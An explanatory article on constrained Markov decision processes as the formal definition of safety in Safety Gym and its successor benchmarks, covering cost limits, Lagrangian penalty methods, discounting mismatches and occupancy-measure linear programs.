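# Constrained Markov decision processes as the definition of safety in Safety Gym and its successors

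## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions step by step to maximize one quantity, the reward, while keeping one or more others, the costs, within set limits. The model comes from operations research, the applied mathematics of problems such as inventories, queues and schedules, and its standard source is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, have since adopted the model as a definition of safety. The reward measures how well the agent does the task, the costs measure harm, and the agent counts as safe if its expected costs stay within the limits. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, uses this definition.

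The engineers who first worked on such problems were mostly concerned with things other than harm. Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Routledge, the book's publisher, lists a chapter on controlling the flow through a single-server queue. The problem is much older than the book. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost under constraints on how often the process visits each state and takes each action there. A delay in a queue and a collision in robotics are costs in the same sense, because the model represents both as numbers attached to steps and adds them up.

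### The problem without constraints

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a marked spot on the floor of a room. Each time it does, a new spot lights up elsewhere, until time runs out. Some patches of the floor are dangerous. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

Without the danger, this is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a probability distribution over starting states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's position and speed and the locations of the goal and the patches. An action is something the agent can do at that moment, such as sending a command to the motors. The reward is a number, such as 1 for reaching a goal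 and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. If earlier events do matter, for instance because they drained a battery, the designer has to include their effect in the state.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In the most general case, it takes the whole history of the episode and returns a probability for each possible action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one always takes the same action in the same state. Grand-Clément points out that random policies can be hard to defend in practice. If the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, for example, someone has to explain why a treatment was chosen partly at random. Random policies are routine in reinforcement learning,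 though. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, defines a policy as a stationary random rule and uses a neural network to compute the probabilities.

To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and that number comes from adding up rewards. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return. For an episode of fixed length a plain sum will do. A process without an end could pile up an infinite total, so the usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The expected return of a policy π is then

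J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and E stands for the expectation, that is, the average over all the ways the episode might go. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the sum. Setting γ to 1 and stopping at the last step gives back the plain sum.

The expectation averages over the episode's starting state, the environment's response to each action, and any randomness in the policy. The goal in an MDP is to find the policy with the highest J_r(π), which is the only criterion for comparing policies.

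The units of reward do not matter either. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are best. A robot that earns 2 per goal therefore has the same best policies as one that earns 1.

### Adding costs and a limit

A CMDP keeps all of this and adds a second number to each step, the cost. For the robot, let the cost be 1 for every step on a dangerous patch and 0 for every other step. The designer adds up costs just as rewards, and the expected cumulative cost of a policy is

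J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ]

again with γ = 1 for a plain sum over an episode. The last ingredient is the cost limit d, the highest expected cumulative cost that the designer will accept. Papers also call it the threshold or the budget. The problem is then:

maximize J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

In words: of all the policies whose expected cumulative cost is no more than d, find one with the highest expected return.

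A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the feasible set contains all such policies. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for dangerous patches and another for battery use. A feasible policy must then meet every limit, and staying well below one does not offset exceeding another. The feasible set can be empty. For example, if every episode begins with the robot standing on a dangerous patch, every policy has a cost above zero, so none can meet a limit of d = 0.

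Nothing in the environment determines the limit d. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper behind Safety Gym, describes it as a number that a human selects. Because d is an absolute figure, it depends on the units of cost. If every cost is multiplied by ten, d must also be multiplied by ten to keep the feasible set the same.

The meaning of a limit also depends on whether the sum is discounted. Ray and colleagues use plain sums in their experiments, whereas Ji and colleagues write their definition with discounting. Under a plain sum, d = 25 means that the robot may spend at most 25 steps per episode on a dangerous patch, on average. Under a discounted sum, the limit no longer corresponds to a number of steps, and harm late in an episode counts for very little. With γ = 0.99, 25 dangerous steps at the start of an episode add up to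 about 22, while the same steps 200 steps later add up to about 3.

Definitions also differ on whether a cost can be negative. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, assumes costs of zero or more, so nothing the agent does later can cancel the cost of a collision. The definition of Ji and colleagues allows any real number, so a designer could assign negative costs to good conduct, which could offset the cost of a collision.

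### A robot with three behaviours

Suppose the robot can behave in only three ways. It can drive fast, straight across the dangerous patches, and reach 20 goals per episode with 60 dangerous steps. It can drive carefully around most of the patches and reach 10 goals with 10 dangerous steps. Or it can stand idle on a safe part of the floor. All figures are expected undiscounted totals per episode, and the limit on dangerous steps is d = 25.

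| Behaviour | Expected return J_r | Expected cumulative cost J_c | Feasible with d = 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 60 | No |
| Careful | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Fast driving is infeasible because 60 is more than 25. Careful driving and idling are both feasible. Feasibility does not depend on return, so idling passes although it achieves nothing, and fast driving would fail however many goals it reached. Feasibility does depend on d, so all three behaviours would be feasible with a limit of 60, and only idling would be with a limit of 5.

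The best policy may not be any of the three rows in the table, because a policy can also choose at random between behaviours.

### A fixed penalty and an adjustable one

There is an older and simpler way to make an agent take account of harm, which is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a number λ in advance, the penalty per unit of cost, and the agent maximizes

J_r(π) − λ·J_c(π)

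This is again an ordinary MDP, with reward r − λc and no limit on cost. The designer fixes λ, the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost, but does not set how much cost the agent incurs.

In the robot example, with λ = 0.1, fast driving scores 20 − 6 = 14 and careful driving scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot drives fast. With λ = 0.5, fast driving scores −10, careful driving 5 and idling 0, so the robot drives carefully. With λ = 2, both kinds of driving score below zero, so the robot stands still. The best-scoring behaviour changes at λ = 0.2, where fast and careful driving tie, and at λ = 1, where careful driving and idling tie. A designer who wants careful driving must choose λ between 0.2 and 1, and finding that range requires knowing the returns and costs of the behaviours beforehand. The table lists them for this toy robot, but for a real robot they are usually what training is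 supposed to discover.

The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. If the robot's reward per goal doubles from 1 to 2, the penalty at which fast and careful driving tie rises from λ = 0.2 to λ = 0.4. A penalty of 0.3, which used to produce careful driving, now produces fast driving. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. Under a cost limit, doubling the reward would not change which policy is best, because the feasible set does not depend on reward and doubling every return preserves their order. In OpenAI's version of the constrained problem, the designer first picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

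Algorithms that adjust the penalty in this way are called Lagrangian methods, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The agent first improves its policy on the reward r − λc with λ held fixed, as in any ordinary MDP. The algorithm then compares the policy's cost with the limit d. It raises λ if the cost is above d, which penalizes harm more heavily in the next round, and lowers λ if the cost is below d, though never below zero. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a rule of this form, in which λ changes in proportion to the gap J_c(π) − d. The designer chooses d and the algorithm sets λ, which the designer would have to choose if the penalty were fixed.

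Behind the procedure stands a single formula, which Ray and colleagues give in general form. For one cost limit it reads

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

The inner minimum enforces the constraint. If a policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ can make the whole expression arbitrarily low, so the policy can never be the maximum. If the cost is less than d, the bracket is negative, the minimum is at λ = 0, and the expression equals the expected return. Maximizing over π therefore maximizes return over the feasible policies.

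Suppose the toy robot's λ starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.002 times the gap between its cost and the limit, and the robot always switches to whichever of its three behaviours scores best. At first it drives fast, at a cost 35 above the limit, and λ rises by 0.07 per round. After three rounds λ is 0.21, just past the tie at 0.2, and the robot switches to careful driving. Its cost is then 15 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.03 to 0.18 and fast driving scores best again. λ keeps crossing 0.2, so the robot keeps changing its behaviour.

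A learning algorithm for a real task makes a small improvement to the policy, then a small change to λ, and repeats the pair many thousands of times, instead of jumping between finished behaviours like this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) names PPO-Lagrangian as the dominant method in practice. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used training algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. The Lagrangian version applies it to reward minus λ times cost.

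## How do Safety Gym and its successors specify safety, and why as a constraint?

When OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, researchers had not settled on a definition of a safe agent. They shared the problem of safe exploration, which is that an agent learning by trial and error will at some point try something harmful. Some researchers labelled states as safe or unsafe and called an agent safe if it never entered an unsafe one. Others asked whether the agent could undo its mistakes, how widely its returns varied, or whether it acted in line with human preferences. Ray and colleagues reviewed these definitions and proposed that the field standardize on constrained reinforcement learning, usually in the form of a CMDP. Without favoring any algorithm, they argued that a designer should specify safety separately from the task, and that a constraint is the natural way to express it.

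OpenAI expected people to measure the safety of AI systems one day, just as they already measured accuracy, and thought governments could base safety standards on such measures.

### The case for constraints

The argument for using constraints begins with engineering practice. Safety engineers keep a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, by restricting which states it may enter and what it may do. Ray and colleagues cite NASA's safety requirements as one example. A constraint on an agent's behaviour looks like the same idea in mathematical form, although the match is close only when the limit is zero, because a limit of 25 allows some exposure to hazards.

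They argue against a single reward function with a fixed penalty λ for harm. As the toy robot with three behaviours showed, the right λ depends on returns and costs that a designer usually learns only through training, so the designer has to guess λ, train an agent, see how much harm it does, and guess again. If the penalty is too severe, the agent may learn nothing, presumably because an untrained robot loses more by moving than it gains.

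A fixed penalty also doesn't account for how the agent behaves during training. Even if the best policy under some λ is perfectly safe, the agent may do a great deal of harm before finding it. This hardly matters in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected that some problems, especially those involving people, would be too hard to simulate well, and that researchers would have to train agents in the real world.

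They hold that constraints, combined with methods that respect them throughout training, solve both problems. They are mostly right about the choice of λ. Lagrangian methods adjust λ automatically, but the designer still has to choose its starting value and how fast it changes. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a later software library, warns that results are sensitive to both settings: large values can leave the agent with little reward, and small ones can leave it above the limit. The designer therefore still has to guess, but anyone can check the guesses after training by comparing the agent's cost with d, which a value of λ alone would not allow.

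The case is weaker for harm during training, because a CMDP defines which policy is best but puts no condition on the policies an algorithm tries while learning. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and add a separate measure, the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of training steps. They also concede that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

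"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, also briefly considers other definitions of safety. A designer could require a minimum return or limit how much the return varies, but both conditions depend on a single reward function and so mix up safety with success at the task. Requiring every mistake to be reversible is sensible for many robots, but it also rules out good actions that the agent cannot undo. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the closest to constrained reinforcement learning. It measures safety and task performance separately but has no standard way to set a limit on either. The paper prefers a limit on the view that safety saturates, meaning that below some level of cost, further reductions make the system no safer in any useful sense.

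Ray and colleagues argue that constraints can express a vast range of things, as long as the designer chooses suitable cost functions. They derive this from the reward hypothesis, stated in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, that reward functions can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes. If that is true, cost functions should be able to describe the things we want an agent to avoid. The argument depends on the hypothesis, which they do not defend. It also concerns the cost functions a designer could write, and the ones in Safety Gym are much simpler.

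### Do constraints only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues devote a section to an objection from AI alignment research, that constrained reinforcement learning moves the alignment problem around without solving it. Alignment is the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. Alignment researchers worry mainly about badly specified reward functions, which look right to the designer but lead the agent to do something the designer never wanted. A CMDP does not remove this risk, because it still needs a reward function. It also needs cost functions, and a mistake in one of those can make an agent unsafe too.

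Many alignment researchers were trying to avoid hand-written functions altogether by learning objectives from people, for instance by asking people to rank examples of an agent's behaviour. Constraints are compatible with this work, because a technique that can learn a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function from them.

Ray and colleagues present the rest of the reply as conjecture. They suggest that splitting a specification into "dos" and "don'ts" makes the safety part easier to learn and more robust. Learning algorithms generally need less data when they can exploit known structure in a problem, and this split might be such a structure. They also expect "don'ts" to transfer better between tasks. A reward function for assembling widgets may be of little use to a robot assembling something else, but a cost function for hitting a human applies whatever the robot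 is building.

That example is convincing, but it is a favourable one, because hitting people is bad in nearly every task. The transfer argument works for general prohibitions like this, but not for every cost function a designer might write. In Safety Gym's own Button task, for example, the robot has to press whichever button is lit, and pressing any other button counts as unsafe. The forbidden buttons change every time a new one lights up, and the rule means nothing in a task without buttons.

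Ray and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but they proposed two experiments for others to run. The first changes the safety requirements while keeping the task the same, to see how quickly an agent adapts. The second changes only the task, to see whether the agent forgets how to be safe as it learns the new one. This second experiment is directly relevant to the claim about "don'ts".

The reply also does not settle the objection when people write the costs by hand, as they do in Safety Gym. The easiest mistake is to leave something out. At the first level of difficulty in the Goal task, the room contains a vase, and the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. This is a documented design choice, but it shows the effect of an omission. Because the constraint limits only what the cost function counts, a robot that knocks the vase across the room has the same safety record as one that drives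 around it.

### How Safety Gym is built

Safety Gym includes a tool for building environments and 27 ready-made ones, all running in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In each, a robot moves around a cluttered floor and tries to complete a task.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a flat plane, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back, so it has to coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. The robots sense their surroundings mainly through a simulated lidar, in which each sensor detects only one kind of object. They therefore receive information about hazards and goals through separate channels, and don't have to identify objects by their appearance.

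The tasks are Goal, Button and Push. In Goal, the robot has to reach a marked circle, and a new circle then appears elsewhere. In Button, it has to press the lit button among several. In Push, it has to push a box into a marked circle. Button and Push also continue with a new goal after each success. The standard environments use dense rewards, which means that the robot earns a bonus for moving towards a goal as well as a reward for completing it. This makes learning easier, because a robot that moves at random may rarely complete a goal.

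The room can contain five kinds of thing for the robot to avoid.

| Element | What it is | What the robot pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor with no physical substance | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that represents a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A large fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Wrong button | Any button except the lit one | Pressing it |
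| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, so researchers can check whether an agent can do the task. Level 1 has some, and level 2 has many more. The Goal task penalizes hazards at level 1 and also vases at level 2. Push does the same with pillars instead of vases. Button has hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons at levels 1 and 2. The software rearranges the room at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorize one safe route.

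At every step the environment returns a cost for each kind of unsafe element, separately from the reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run in Safety Gym unchanged and ignore the costs. By default each cost is an indicator, 1 if the robot did the unsafe thing in that step and 0 otherwise, whatever the severity. The environment also returns an aggregate cost, which is either the sum of the separate costs or a single indicator of whether any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues use the single indicator in their experiments, so a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard gets an aggregate cost of 1 for that step, the same as if it had only touched the vase.

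A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, and Safety Gym supplies the separate signals that this would need. A designer could allow 20 steps in hazards and no contact with gremlins. The experiments instead set one limit on the total of all the costs, so a robot that stays out of the hazards can touch gremlins up to the full limit.

The environments supply only the cost of each step. The algorithm determines the form of the constraint, and the designer has to choose the limit on cost. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues used plain sums of cost over episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25.

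The robot may thus act unsafely in 2.5% of its steps, on average. The same limit applies to every robot and task at both levels, although level 2 is far more crowded. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes), and Doggo trained for ten times as long.

The results confirmed that reward and safety conflict in these tasks. Agents trained with plain PPO, which ignores cost, earned high returns but went well over the cost limit. Averaged over the 18 environments with unsafe elements, PPO-Lagrangian had 2.6% of PPO's excess cost and 24% of its return. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues because an earlier comparison had favoured CPO. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit closely but earned essentially no return, so the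 agent satisfied the safety specification without learning anything useful.

### What Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe kept and changed

Researchers at Peking University built the first successors, largely for practical reasons. Safety Gym depended on separate software to connect it to MuJoCo, and the maintainers of that software stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the environments in Safety-Gymnasium to work with MuJoCo directly. They kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots; the three tasks; the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins; and the CMDP as the definition of the problem.

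They also added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), tasks in which several agents control different parts of one body, and tasks in which the robot sees through a camera. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost for crossing the walls that cut off part of it. In the Velocity tasks, simulated bodies earn more reward the faster they move, but the cost also depends on their speed, so the agent cannot avoid the conflict by finding a clever route, as it sometimes can in Goal.

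Another group of tasks has two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. In one of these, a forefinger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, and the cost is 1 whenever it turns more than 10. A harder version restricts three joints, and the cost is 1 whether one of them is out of range or all three are. The aggregate indicator in Safety Gym works the same way.

Ji and colleagues released the environments with Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), a library of 16 algorithms. Some are Lagrangian, and others correct each update so that the new policy stays close to the feasible set. When they compare SafePO with older implementations, they use a cost limit of 25, the same as in 2019, for both navigation and velocity tasks. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover every form of constraint, and mention in particular the human considerations that arise when people work alongside AI systems.

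Much the same group wrote OmniSafe (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a larger library for training and comparing safe agents, which they present as infrastructure for the whole field. OpenAI had published its own algorithms with Safety Gym but never updated them, and the software they relied on became obsolete. One of OmniSafe's stated aims is to standardize the tools and methods of safe reinforcement learning. If it succeeds, more researchers will adopt its way of stating the problem.

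That statement is the ordinary CMDP formulation. OmniSafe's documentation goes further when it says that the Lagrangian method "turns unsafe algorithm to a safe one," which makes sense only if "safe" means "within the cost limit". The same page cautions that the method may not work for every task and has difficulty handling several costs at once. That difficulty is a practical reason for combining all harms into a single cost, even though a CMDP allows several.

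OmniSafe lets researchers use formulations other than the standard CMDP. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the OmniSafe paper, list three families of algorithms that do so. Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to what the agent observes, a form of state augmentation, and Simmer builds on the same idea. The third family ends the episode early when the agent breaks the constraint. To switch from the standard CMDP to Sauté, a user replaces one component, the adapter between the environment and the learning algorithm.

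OmniSafe lists the cost limit among the settings for Lagrangian algorithms and describes it as "Tolerance of constraint violation", but doesn't give a default value. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, which reports benchmark results for algorithms that learn from their current policy's experience, uses a limit of 25 throughout. So does *Off-Policy Algorithms*, which covers algorithms that reuse older experience. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with those results has to use 25 too, even if that number doesn't suit the task.

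Alternative formulations also use the limit of 25 unsafe steps to specify safety. In the benchmark that OmniSafe reports, the early-terminating version of PPO has an average cost of exactly 25.00, with no variation, on five of the eight navigation tasks. Its agents apparently kept taking unsafe steps until they reached the limit and the episode stopped.

### Discounted costs in the definition, plain sums in the scores

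Safety Gym's experiments limit and measure the same undiscounted sum of costs. Safety-Gymnasium defines its constraint using discounted costs, but Ji and colleagues score agents by their undiscounted episodic cost and compare that with a limit of 25. The difference between the discounted and undiscounted totals is large.

Take a robot that does something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, evenly spread over time. Its expected cost is 0.025 a step. Over 1,000 steps the plain sum is 25, exactly at the limit. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is

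0.025 + 0.99·0.025 + 0.99²·0.025 + … = 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5

The discounted cost is only a tenth of the limit of 25. If the limit applied to discounted cost, the robot could be unsafe ten times as often, in a quarter of all its steps, and still satisfy the constraint. Its episodic cost would then be 250.

The robot could do worse if its unsafe steps came late in the episode. Suppose it does nothing unsafe for 138 steps and then stays in a hazard for the remaining 862. Each of those 862 steps has a cost of 1, but the first is weighted by only 0.99¹³⁸, about 0.25, and the rest by even less. The discounted sum is just under 25, so the robot satisfies the definition with a limit of 25 and γ = 0.99, even though its undiscounted cost for the episode is 862, more than 34 times the limit.

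The published code avoids the worst of this problem because it applies the limit to plain sums during training as well. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* explains that the library updates the multiplier λ in every training round from the total cost violation of the current episodes. OmniSafe also updates λ from episode costs. If the robot in the last example trained under such a rule, its 862 unsafe steps would raise λ until its behavior changed.

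Discounting still affects the agent's estimate of how much harm an action will lead to, because OmniSafe has a separate discount factor for costs. With a factor of 0.99, a collision 300 steps from now has a weight of about 0.05. The algorithm therefore sets λ, the penalty on harm, from whole episodes, while the agent's estimates give more weight to nearer consequences. A higher λ increases the penalty for every harm, but it does not change the weight of a late harm relative to an early one. This probably matters little for a robot on a hazard, where the cost is immediate, but it would matter more where an action causes harm much later.

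Because of this mismatch, a proof that an algorithm keeps discounted cost below d does not guarantee that its episodic cost stays below d, and the benchmark tests only episodic cost. A reader who wants to know what "safe" means in a given experiment has to check how the researchers computed the score, and cannot rely on the definition at the front of the paper.

### The default in 2026

The formulation was still in use in June 2026, when Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) at Eindhoven University of Technology published *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs both the simulation and the learning on graphics processors, with training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. They list several other ways to formulate safety, including limits that must hold at every step and limits that must hold in every episode. In their experiments they use a bound on expected cumulative discounted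 cost because, they write, it is "the most widely adopted approach" in the field, and they note that CRAX could accommodate the other formulations.

The argument for constraints in CRAX closely resembles the one made for Safety Gym in 2019. With an explicit constraint, the designer doesn't have to balance performance and safety. CRAX also includes the fixed penalty among the tested methods, so users can compare it with the constrained algorithms.

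CRAX has eight families of tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Some, such as Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity, descend from Safety-Gymnasium. In a new family, a simulated spider has to keep certain legs off the ground, and the number of legs increases by one at each level. The costs are more varied than Safety Gym's default indicators. Speeding and touching the ground with the wrong leg each incur a flat cost of 1, but the cost of entering a hazard region can increase with the robot's depth inside it, and the cost of rising above a height limit increases with the body's height. So at least one current benchmark grades some harms by severity in its standard tasks.

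Tomilin and colleagues keep the same limit, calling a policy safe when its episodic cost is below 25. They train each agent for 500 million steps, fifty times as many as Point and Car had in 2019, and average the final policy's cost over 128 episodes. They also vary the limit in a separate experiment, whereas the older benchmark tables fix it at 25.

CRAX repeats the discounting mismatch. Its definition discounts costs, but its evaluation uses undiscounted sums to estimate them. The definition also requires the expected cost from every possible state to stay within the limit, while the reported score is an average over episodes, which can hide a bad starting position. Suppose a policy has no cost from nine of ten starting positions and a cost of 200 from the tenth. Its average cost is 20, so it passes the test even though its cost from the tenth position is far above the limit.

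Other 2026 papers, including *SHAPO* and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, also start from a constrained problem. The model has also returned to operations research, where it originated. Tomilin and colleagues list SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 set of operations research problems, among the benchmarks that bound expected discounted cost. These examples are not a count of the literature, but they suggest that a researcher who enters the field in 2026 will meet the CMDP as the normal way to pose the problem, and other formulations as departures from it.

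Several of the Peking University researchers behind Safety-Gymnasium also helped bring the approach to language models with *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of how helpful and how harmful the answers are, and learns a reward function from the first and a cost function from the second. A Lagrangian method then maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. Ji and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as evidence that safe reinforcement learning can make language models less toxic. It also learns the "don'ts" from people instead of relying on rules written by hand, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei had proposed in reply to their critics.

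## What does an agent do when it maximizes reward under a cost limit?

The toy robot can drive fast, for 20 goals and 60 dangerous steps per episode, or carefully, for 10 goals and 10 dangerous steps, or it can stand idle. With a limit of 25, careful driving is the best of the three behaviours that are feasible, but it leaves room for 15 more dangerous steps. The robot can use that room by driving fast now and then. Let it choose at random before each episode, fast with probability p and careful otherwise. Its expected totals are then

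J_c = 60p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 50p

J_r = 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p

Expected return and expected cost both rise with p, the probability of driving fast, so the best p is the largest one that keeps the expected cost at or below 25, which is 0.3. The robot then drives fast in 30% of episodes and carefully in 70%, with an expected cost of 25 and an expected return of 13. If it mixed fast driving with idling instead, it could drive fast in about 42% of episodes, but its expected return would be only 8.3. Under the best policy, the cost of each fast episode is far above 25, which the constraint permits because it limits only the average.

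### The price of a dangerous step

If the designer lowers the limit from 25 to 24, p falls to 0.28 and the return falls by 0.2 goals, to 12.8. This rate of 0.2 goals per dangerous step is the value of the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, written λ*, which economists would call a shadow price. The rate is 0.2 because switching an episode from careful to fast driving adds 10 goals and 50 dangerous steps.

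| Limit d | Best policy | Return | Cost | Multiplier λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Careful 50%, idle 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 | Fast 30%, careful 70% | 13 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 40 | Fast 60%, careful 40% | 16 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 80 | Fast | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The multiplier measures how much reward the agent gains from the danger, not how bad the danger is. λ* is 0.2 whether the patches on the floor are puddles or open shafts, as long as the designer counts them the same way and the returns stay the same.

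With a limit of 5, 25 or 40, the robot uses its whole allowance of dangerous steps. With a limit of 80, it leaves 20 unused because they wouldn't help it reach more goals. In every CMDP with one cost limit, a best policy either uses the whole limit or has a return that no other policy can beat, even by exceeding the limit. To see why, suppose a best policy stays strictly below the limit and some other policy has a higher return. That other policy must exceed the limit, since otherwise the first would not be the best. But the agent could follow the other policy in a few episodes and the first policy in the rest, keeping the average cost within the limit and getting a higher return. So the first policy was not the best.

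A best policy therefore either spends the whole limit or has the highest return of any policy, feasible or not. In the second case the limit makes no difference, and its price is zero. Optimization textbooks call this complementary slackness and write it as

λ*·(J_c(π*) − d) = 0

where π* is the best policy. At least one of the two factors has to be zero. In Safety Gym, where reward and safety conflict, a perfectly trained agent would sit at 25. It has no reason to stay lower if each dangerous step brings it some reward.

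A cost limit differs from a fixed penalty as a cap on emissions differs from a tax. The limit fixes the amount of cost and lets the penalty per unit of cost (the multiplier) adjust, while a fixed penalty does the reverse. If a new motor let the fast robot reach 40 goals instead of 20, the best policy under the limit would still be fast in 30% of episodes, and the multiplier would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

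### Why no fixed penalty gives the same answer

A robot that maximizes reward minus 0.2 times cost can exceed the cost limit, even though 0.2 is the multiplier at the solution. At that penalty, fast driving scores 20 − 12 = 8 and careful driving scores 10 − 2 = 8. Every mixture of the two also scores 8, including the 30/70 mixture (13 − 5). A robot that drove fast in every episode would therefore maximize its objective with an average cost of 60.

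Unless the penalty is exactly 0.2 or 1, where two behaviours tie, a single behaviour scores highest. The expected cost is therefore 60 for penalties below 0.2, 10 for penalties between 0.2 and 1, and 0 for penalties above 1. Ray and colleagues object that a designer has to guess the right penalty, but in the toy problem no penalty guarantees an expected cost of 25.

These jumps are large partly because the robot has only three behaviours. If it could choose any speed, the trade-off between goals and danger might be a smooth curve, and each penalty could then make exactly one speed optimal. With finitely many states and actions, though, the trade-off always consists of straight segments, and for each segment some penalty makes all the policies on it equally good. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that practical Lagrangian training has a similar problem, and often ends with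 a policy that is either unsafe or too cautious to do much of the task.

### Occupancy measures and the need for chance

Tossing a coin before each episode to choose a policy is awkward because the robot has to remember the result until the episode ends. There is a way of describing policies that shows the robot doesn't need this memory, and it also turns the whole problem into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. Szepesvári (2020) explains the steps in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, and most of them come from Altman's book.

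Instead of listing what a policy does in each state, one can record how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ)·[ P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ·P(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²·P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

Here P is the probability under π of being in state s and taking action a at the given step. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so ν(s,a) is the share of discounted time spent in s taking a. The expected return is the sum of ν(s,a)·r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ν. If two policies have occupancy measures ν₁ and ν₂, the average of the two measures gives the average of their returns and the average of their costs.

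The CMDP then becomes a search over tables of numbers x(s,a):

maximize Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)·d, and x(s,a) ≥ 0,

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ·Σ x(s′,a′)·P(s | s′,a′)

In the last line, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The line requires the time spent in a state to match the flow into it, from starts and from other states. Every table that meets this requirement is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing x(s,a) by its total over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a there.

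The recovered policy depends only on the current state, so for any policy that uses memory there is a memoryless one with the same expected return and cost. The best policy may still need to randomize, but with n cost limits there is always a best policy that randomizes in at most n states. A robot with a single limit could act deterministically everywhere except, say, at one fork between a short, dangerous route and a long, safe one.

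These results assume finitely many states and actions and a single discount factor for the reward and every cost. For episodes of fixed length, the designer has to include the step number in the state. The results need a single discount factor because each occupancy measure is defined for only one, but OmniSafe lets users discount costs separately. Szepesvári cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg (2000) that when many constraints each have their own discount factor, even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently.

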